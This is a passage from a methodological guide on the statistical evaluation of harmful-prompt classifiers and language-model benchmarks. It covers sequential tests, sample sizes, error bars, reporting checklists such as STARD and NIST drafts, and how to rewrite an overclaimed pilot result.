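The same method works for the AUC if the team matches each new harmful item with a new harmless one and records whether the classifier ranks the pair correctly. Pairing the items this way loses the information from comparing every harmful item with every harmless one. To show that a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 exceeds 0.80, the test needs a little over 80 pairs on average. An ordinary one-sided test with 50 items per class would have about 80% power to show this, so a team that can fix its sample size in advance should usually do so.

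Researchers have begun to use sequential methods to evaluate language models. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, combine sequential tests with rules for stopping when more items would add little, or when the test can already detect a difference of the chosen size. On a leaderboard of models that process images and text, they cut computation by 80% in one setting that allowed a confidence interval 2.5 points wide. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) determined whether each model belonged in the top three on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using 6.2% of a full evaluation. It also notes that ordinary methods can establish more at an early check planned in advance.

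These savings come from benchmarks whose questions and answers already exist, so stopping early mainly saves computation. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, and 6.2% of them is still around 870. In a safety pilot, stopping early would save the team from labeling more items, which is a larger saving per item but on far fewer items.

The guarantees also require testing the items in random order. If a team tests its easy items first, the score may reach 20 before the hard ones appear. The simple methods are also invalid when testers use early results to choose the next items, as red-teamers do when they pursue a weakness. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this kind of audit and says that no earlier e-value framework did.

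### Which items to add first

Labelling the existing items a second time is often the best use of the budget, because adding items with the same labelling faults won't correct the wrong labels. The second labeller should check all 100 items without seeing the classifier's scores. Rechecking only the items where the classifier disagreed with the label would correct label errors that make it look worse but miss those that make it look better.

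If the labels are sound, the team should next consider the class sizes. With 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.078. Adding 40 harmless items leaves a standard error that still rounds to 0.078, while adding 40 harmful items lowers it to 0.037. In a balanced pilot, the team should add to both classes unless one costs far more than the other.

New items should come from new sources, because more paraphrases of the same prompts add little information. The new sources should resemble those of the prompts the classifier will receive in use. Avery and colleagues warn that pilots in enthusiastic "home" hospitals can overestimate how well recruitment will go elsewhere. Similarly, a team that writes all its own prompts can overestimate how well the classifier will perform on other people's.

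If the decision depends on telling borderline requests from dangerous ones, the team should add hard harmless items first. In the earlier example with 25 ordinary and 25 borderline harmless items, the classifier had an AUC of only 0.71 on the borderline ones. Adding 75 more borderline items lowers the standard error of that AUC from 0.060 to 0.047. It also lowers the overall AUC from 0.85 to 0.77, although the classifier has not changed. The team should therefore report the two groups separately, or weight them by their shares of real traffic, before applying any cutoff to the combined result.

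## What to report about uncertainty

An AUC of 0.85 from a classifier that a team finished before testing it on 100 unrelated items is much stronger evidence than the same AUC from the best of 20 variants tested on paraphrases of 20 prompts. Readers can tell the two apart only if the team reports when it finished the classifier, how many variants it tried, and how the test items are related. Most published evaluations of language models omit even the confidence interval.

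### Current practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this figure as evidence that statistics is an afterthought in AI evaluation.

The figure is approximate because one main reviewer coded each paper. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers a second time, agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers academic benchmarks, not classifier pilots or AI companies' own reports.

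The 16% figure may make the situation look better than it is. Under statistical methods, Bean and colleagues list GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. Those leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which is often larger. Some of the 71 papers may have reported only variation between runs. An ordinary confidence interval also assumes that items were drawn at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items that way.

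When developers publish error bars, readers often can't tell what the bars represent. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives two examples. Scale AI, a data-labelling company that runs leaderboards, prints a mean plus or minus an unlabelled number. Anthropic has labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe a standard error or a confidence interval. Taken literally, the label could also mean that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem but kept the problems fixed. The bars would then leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

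A pilot report needs to say what the number after "±" means. Suppose a team reports its AUC as "0.85 ± 0.04". If 0.04 is the standard error, the team tested about 50 items per class and the 95% interval is roughly 0.76 to 0.91. If 0.04 is half the width of a 95% interval, the team tested about 180 items per class.

Software is part of the problem. Arawjo found that Weave and promptfoo, two common industry tools for running evaluations, did not quantify uncertainty. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, describes the adoption of better methods as uneven.

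### Miller's recommendations

The best-known guide for language model evaluations is by a researcher at Anthropic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes five recommendations:

1. Compute the standard error of each average score from the central limit theorem, and print it in parentheses under the score, next to the number of questions.
2. If the questions come in related groups, compute a clustered standard error and report the number of groups too.
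3. Reduce random variation by averaging several answers to each question or, where the model answers without reasoning first, by using the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.
4. Compare two models through their differences on each question, and report the average difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores.
5. Calculate in advance what size of difference the evaluation could detect.

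For the second recommendation, Miller gives standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below follows from the ratio of the two standard errors:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
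| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP and RACE-H contain several questions on each passage of text, and MGSM contains translations of the same questions. With ten versions of each question, the MGSM result implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, far below the 0.74 that Qiu measured for variants of mathematics problems. A team therefore can't use another benchmark's intraclass correlation for its own evaluation, and readers need to know how many sources the team's items came from.

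The third recommendation comes with a warning against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make results more stable. At a temperature of zero, a judge that would otherwise flag an item 60% of the time flags it every time. In Miller's example with true/false questions, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce. A team should test a prompted classifier at the temperature it will use in deployment, and report that temperature.

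Miller illustrates the fourth recommendation with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but the paired intervals for both leads include zero. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the third, with a paired interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. A reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought, even though only Galleon's lead has an interval that excludes zero. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong. According to Anthropic, the correlation between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks is usually between 0.3 and 0.7.

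Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Under the same assumptions, an evaluation with 100 questions can detect a difference of about 9 points. When the number of questions is fixed, researchers can use Miller's formula to calculate the smallest difference they could detect and decide whether the evaluation is worth running.

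### Checklists and official guidance

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. One question, reproduced in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. To answer yes, authors need error bars, intervals or tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. Under the guidelines, which also appear in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, with 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, the symmetric interval for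 an AUC of 0.85 extends to 1.003, above the maximum possible AUC of 1.

The NeurIPS guidelines apply to any experiment, so they don't cover class sizes or thresholds. Bean and colleagues offer a more specific checklist for benchmarks. On statistics, they recommend reporting the sample size and justifying its power, giving uncertainty estimates for all primary scores, describing any human raters, and using measures that preserve real disagreement between raters. They also suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

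The closest match to a classifier pilot is a medical standard. STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, which also sort cases into two classes and compare the result with a reference label. Authors who follow the 2015 version report:

- how they selected participants, and whether these were a consecutive, random or convenience series
- whether the people who decided the true diagnosis knew the test result
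- which cutoffs they set in advance and which they explored afterwards
- how they chose the sample size
- a table of test results against true diagnoses
- accuracy estimates with a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval

STARD-AI, the 2025 extension of STARD for AI, adds items on how researchers collected and divided their data, how they evaluated the AI system, and whether it is biased against particular groups. Neither version sets a minimum sample size or prescribes an interval method, so a study with 12 positive cases can comply fully.

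Government guidance is newer and less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an initial draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the practices as voluntary. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do, but its introduction says many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton, quotes this passage and urges NIST to widen the scope.

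*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 blog post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, mainly advises evaluators to share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The post is part of a series by members of an international network of government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute describes it as a case for maximum transparency.

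According to Arawjo, the NIST and Canadian guidance both call for 95% confidence intervals but give no recommendations for small samples or for scores from LLM judges. Such guidance can also exclude safety classifiers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes the interpretation of results and "safeguard" testing (adversarial probing for weaknesses). A pilot that includes prompts written to evade a guard model would probably count as safeguard testing.

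### Where the advice conflicts

The main disagreement is over what to print next to a score. Miller recommends a standard error, which a reader can multiply by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of error. Arawjo prefers a confidence interval, because standard errors depend on a normal distribution and can lead to overconfident conclusions. The NeurIPS guidelines accept one-sigma error bars if authors label them as one-sigma. If authors have not verified that their errors are normally distributed, the guidelines prefer the label "2-sigma" to "96% confidence interval".

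For a small pilot, Arawjo's advice is better. If a classifier catches all 50 harmful items, Miller's format gives "100% (0.0%)", and the standard error of zero makes the result look certain. The 95% Wilson interval is 93% to 100%, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93%.

Bowyer and colleagues object to using the central limit theorem for small evaluations. Miller's argument for using it assumes a large number of questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A classifier team can follow Miller's advice on related items, paired comparisons and power, and use an interval designed for small samples.

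Another NIST report, AI 800-3, uses generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate both how hard each question is and how well each model performs. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this often measured uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods. But a pilot of one classifier usually has only one result per item, so the regression cannot distinguish a hard item from an unlucky result. Arawjo also notes that such models are difficult to fit to small evaluations.

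### A medical report with 12 positive cases

A recent medical study gives an example of careful but imperfect reporting of a very small test. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* (Ma, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to classify spinal tumours from MRI scans. The network was tested on 50 patients, 12 of whom had malignant tumours. It detected 11 of the 12, a detection rate of 91.7% with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 61.5 to 99.8%.

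Ma and colleagues give the rate, the interval and the number of malignant cases together in the abstract, and warn that the estimates are very uncertain. They explain that with 12 malignant cases the interval is about 38 points wide, and that they therefore designed the study to estimate performance, not to demonstrate superiority. They chose the threshold (0.5), the main outcome (the AUC) and the main competitor (a network called ConvNeXt-Tiny) in advance. They also set the test patients aside before any modelling and ran the final model on the test set once.

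The published counts show how little separates the two networks. The paper's own network classified 46 patients correctly (92%) and ConvNeXt-Tiny classified 45 (90%). Both caught 11 malignant tumours, so the difference was one benign case. The abstract's claim that the paper's network had the highest point estimates of all the networks compared is true, but its lead in accuracy over the strongest competitor comes from that one patient.

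Naming the interval method also lets a reader check the interval. For an AUC of 0.921, Ma and colleagues give a Hanley-McNeil interval of 0.812 to 1.000. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.03, so they evidently cut it off at 1. The logit interval from the same standard error is 0.72 to 0.98, which puts the lower limit about 0.09 lower.

Ma and colleagues also describe the patients in each class. Across the full dataset, patients with benign tumours had an average age of 39.8 and those with malignant tumours 65.1. If ages within each class are roughly normal, ranking patients by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.93, slightly higher than the network's. They acknowledge that age could be a confounder, but report AUCs of 0.89 to 0.92 within three age groups in cross-validation, so the network probably uses more than age. Without the ages, readers could not have spotted this possible confounder.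 The equivalent for a safety classifier would be the average length of the harmful and harmless items, along with their topics and origins.

### A minimum report

A reader should be able to recalculate the interval, widen it if the items are related, and apply the error rates to a different base rate. The table lists the information needed to do this for the running example at its high threshold. Any details not already given in the example are made up.

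| What to report | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items by class and source | 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each from a different user | Judge the effective sample size |
| How the team chose the items | Random draws from two logs, no unclear cases dropped | Decide which traffic the result applies to |
| How the team labelled them | Two people who could not see the scores; they disagreed on 4 items and a third person decided | Estimate the effect of wrong labels |
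| AUC, interval and method | 0.85, 95% logit interval 0.76 to 0.91 | Check the interval and compare it with others |
| Raw counts at the threshold | 14 of 50 harmful and 1 of 50 harmless prompts flagged | Calculate precision at any base rate |
| Variants tried | One on these items; 12 earlier ones on other data | Judge the bias from picking a winner |
| Decisions fixed in advance | Classifier, threshold, main measure and rule for a larger test | Separate planned results from later findings |
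| Item-level scores | A file with an identifier, source, label and score for each item | Redo the analysis or try another threshold |

The number of variants is probably the easiest entry to leave out, because teams seldom think of a changed prompt or a different layer as a separate classifier. The count should include every version scored on the pilot items, even informally. If nobody kept track, the team should say so and treat the AUC as possibly inflated.

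A team can record its advance decisions in a dated file in the project's code repository instead of a public registry, provided it writes the file before scoring the items. If the team later changes its threshold, it should report the results at both thresholds and explain the change.

The score file is the most useful entry because readers can use it to make up for omissions elsewhere. With the scores, they can use DeLong's method instead of a formula based on the AUC alone. If they also have the sources, they can resample the sources. If another team runs its own classifier on the same items, readers can use both teams' score files to make a paired comparison.

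A team can publish the file without publishing the prompts. For example, it can release its labels and scores but keep instructions for making a weapon private. Another reason to keep some items private is that developers may otherwise train later models on them, deliberately or not, so Bean and colleagues recommend a held-out set. However, other teams can then run their classifiers on the private items only if the first team gives them access or runs the test for them.

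### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the team's draft summary of the running example reads:

> Our classifier identifies harmful prompts with 85% accuracy, significantly outperforming earlier work (80%), and is ready for deployment.

A defensible version is longer:

> In a pilot on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, drawn at random from two logs, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85 (95% logit interval 0.76 to 0.91). At a threshold fixed beforehand, it flagged 14 harmful prompts (28%, Wilson interval 17 to 42%) and 1 harmless prompt (2%, 0.4 to 10.5%). The pilot was not designed to compare the classifier with earlier work or to show that it is ready for use.

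Describing the result as "85% accuracy" confuses accuracy, the share of prompts classified correctly, with the AUC, the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. At this threshold, the classifier correctly classifies 14 harmful and 49 harmless prompts, an accuracy of 63%. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, no threshold would give an expected accuracy above about 77%.

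The claim "identifies harmful prompts" has no stated limits. The new version names the two logs because the result may not hold for prompts from other users or in other languages. It also includes the class sizes and interval method so that readers can reproduce the interval.

The team should remove the phrase "significantly outperforming earlier work." Even if the earlier classifier's AUC were known to be exactly 0.80, the observed 0.85 would be only 1.1 standard errors above it. The earlier figure also has sampling error and comes from different prompts. The team could restore a comparison after running both classifiers on the same items and reporting an interval for the difference.

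**"Ready for deployment"** depends on error rates that the draft omits. The new version gives the counts at the threshold the team would use, where the classifier missed 36 of the 50 harmful prompts. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain. In a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day, an interval of 0.35 to 10.5% means 350 to 10,500 false alarms daily.
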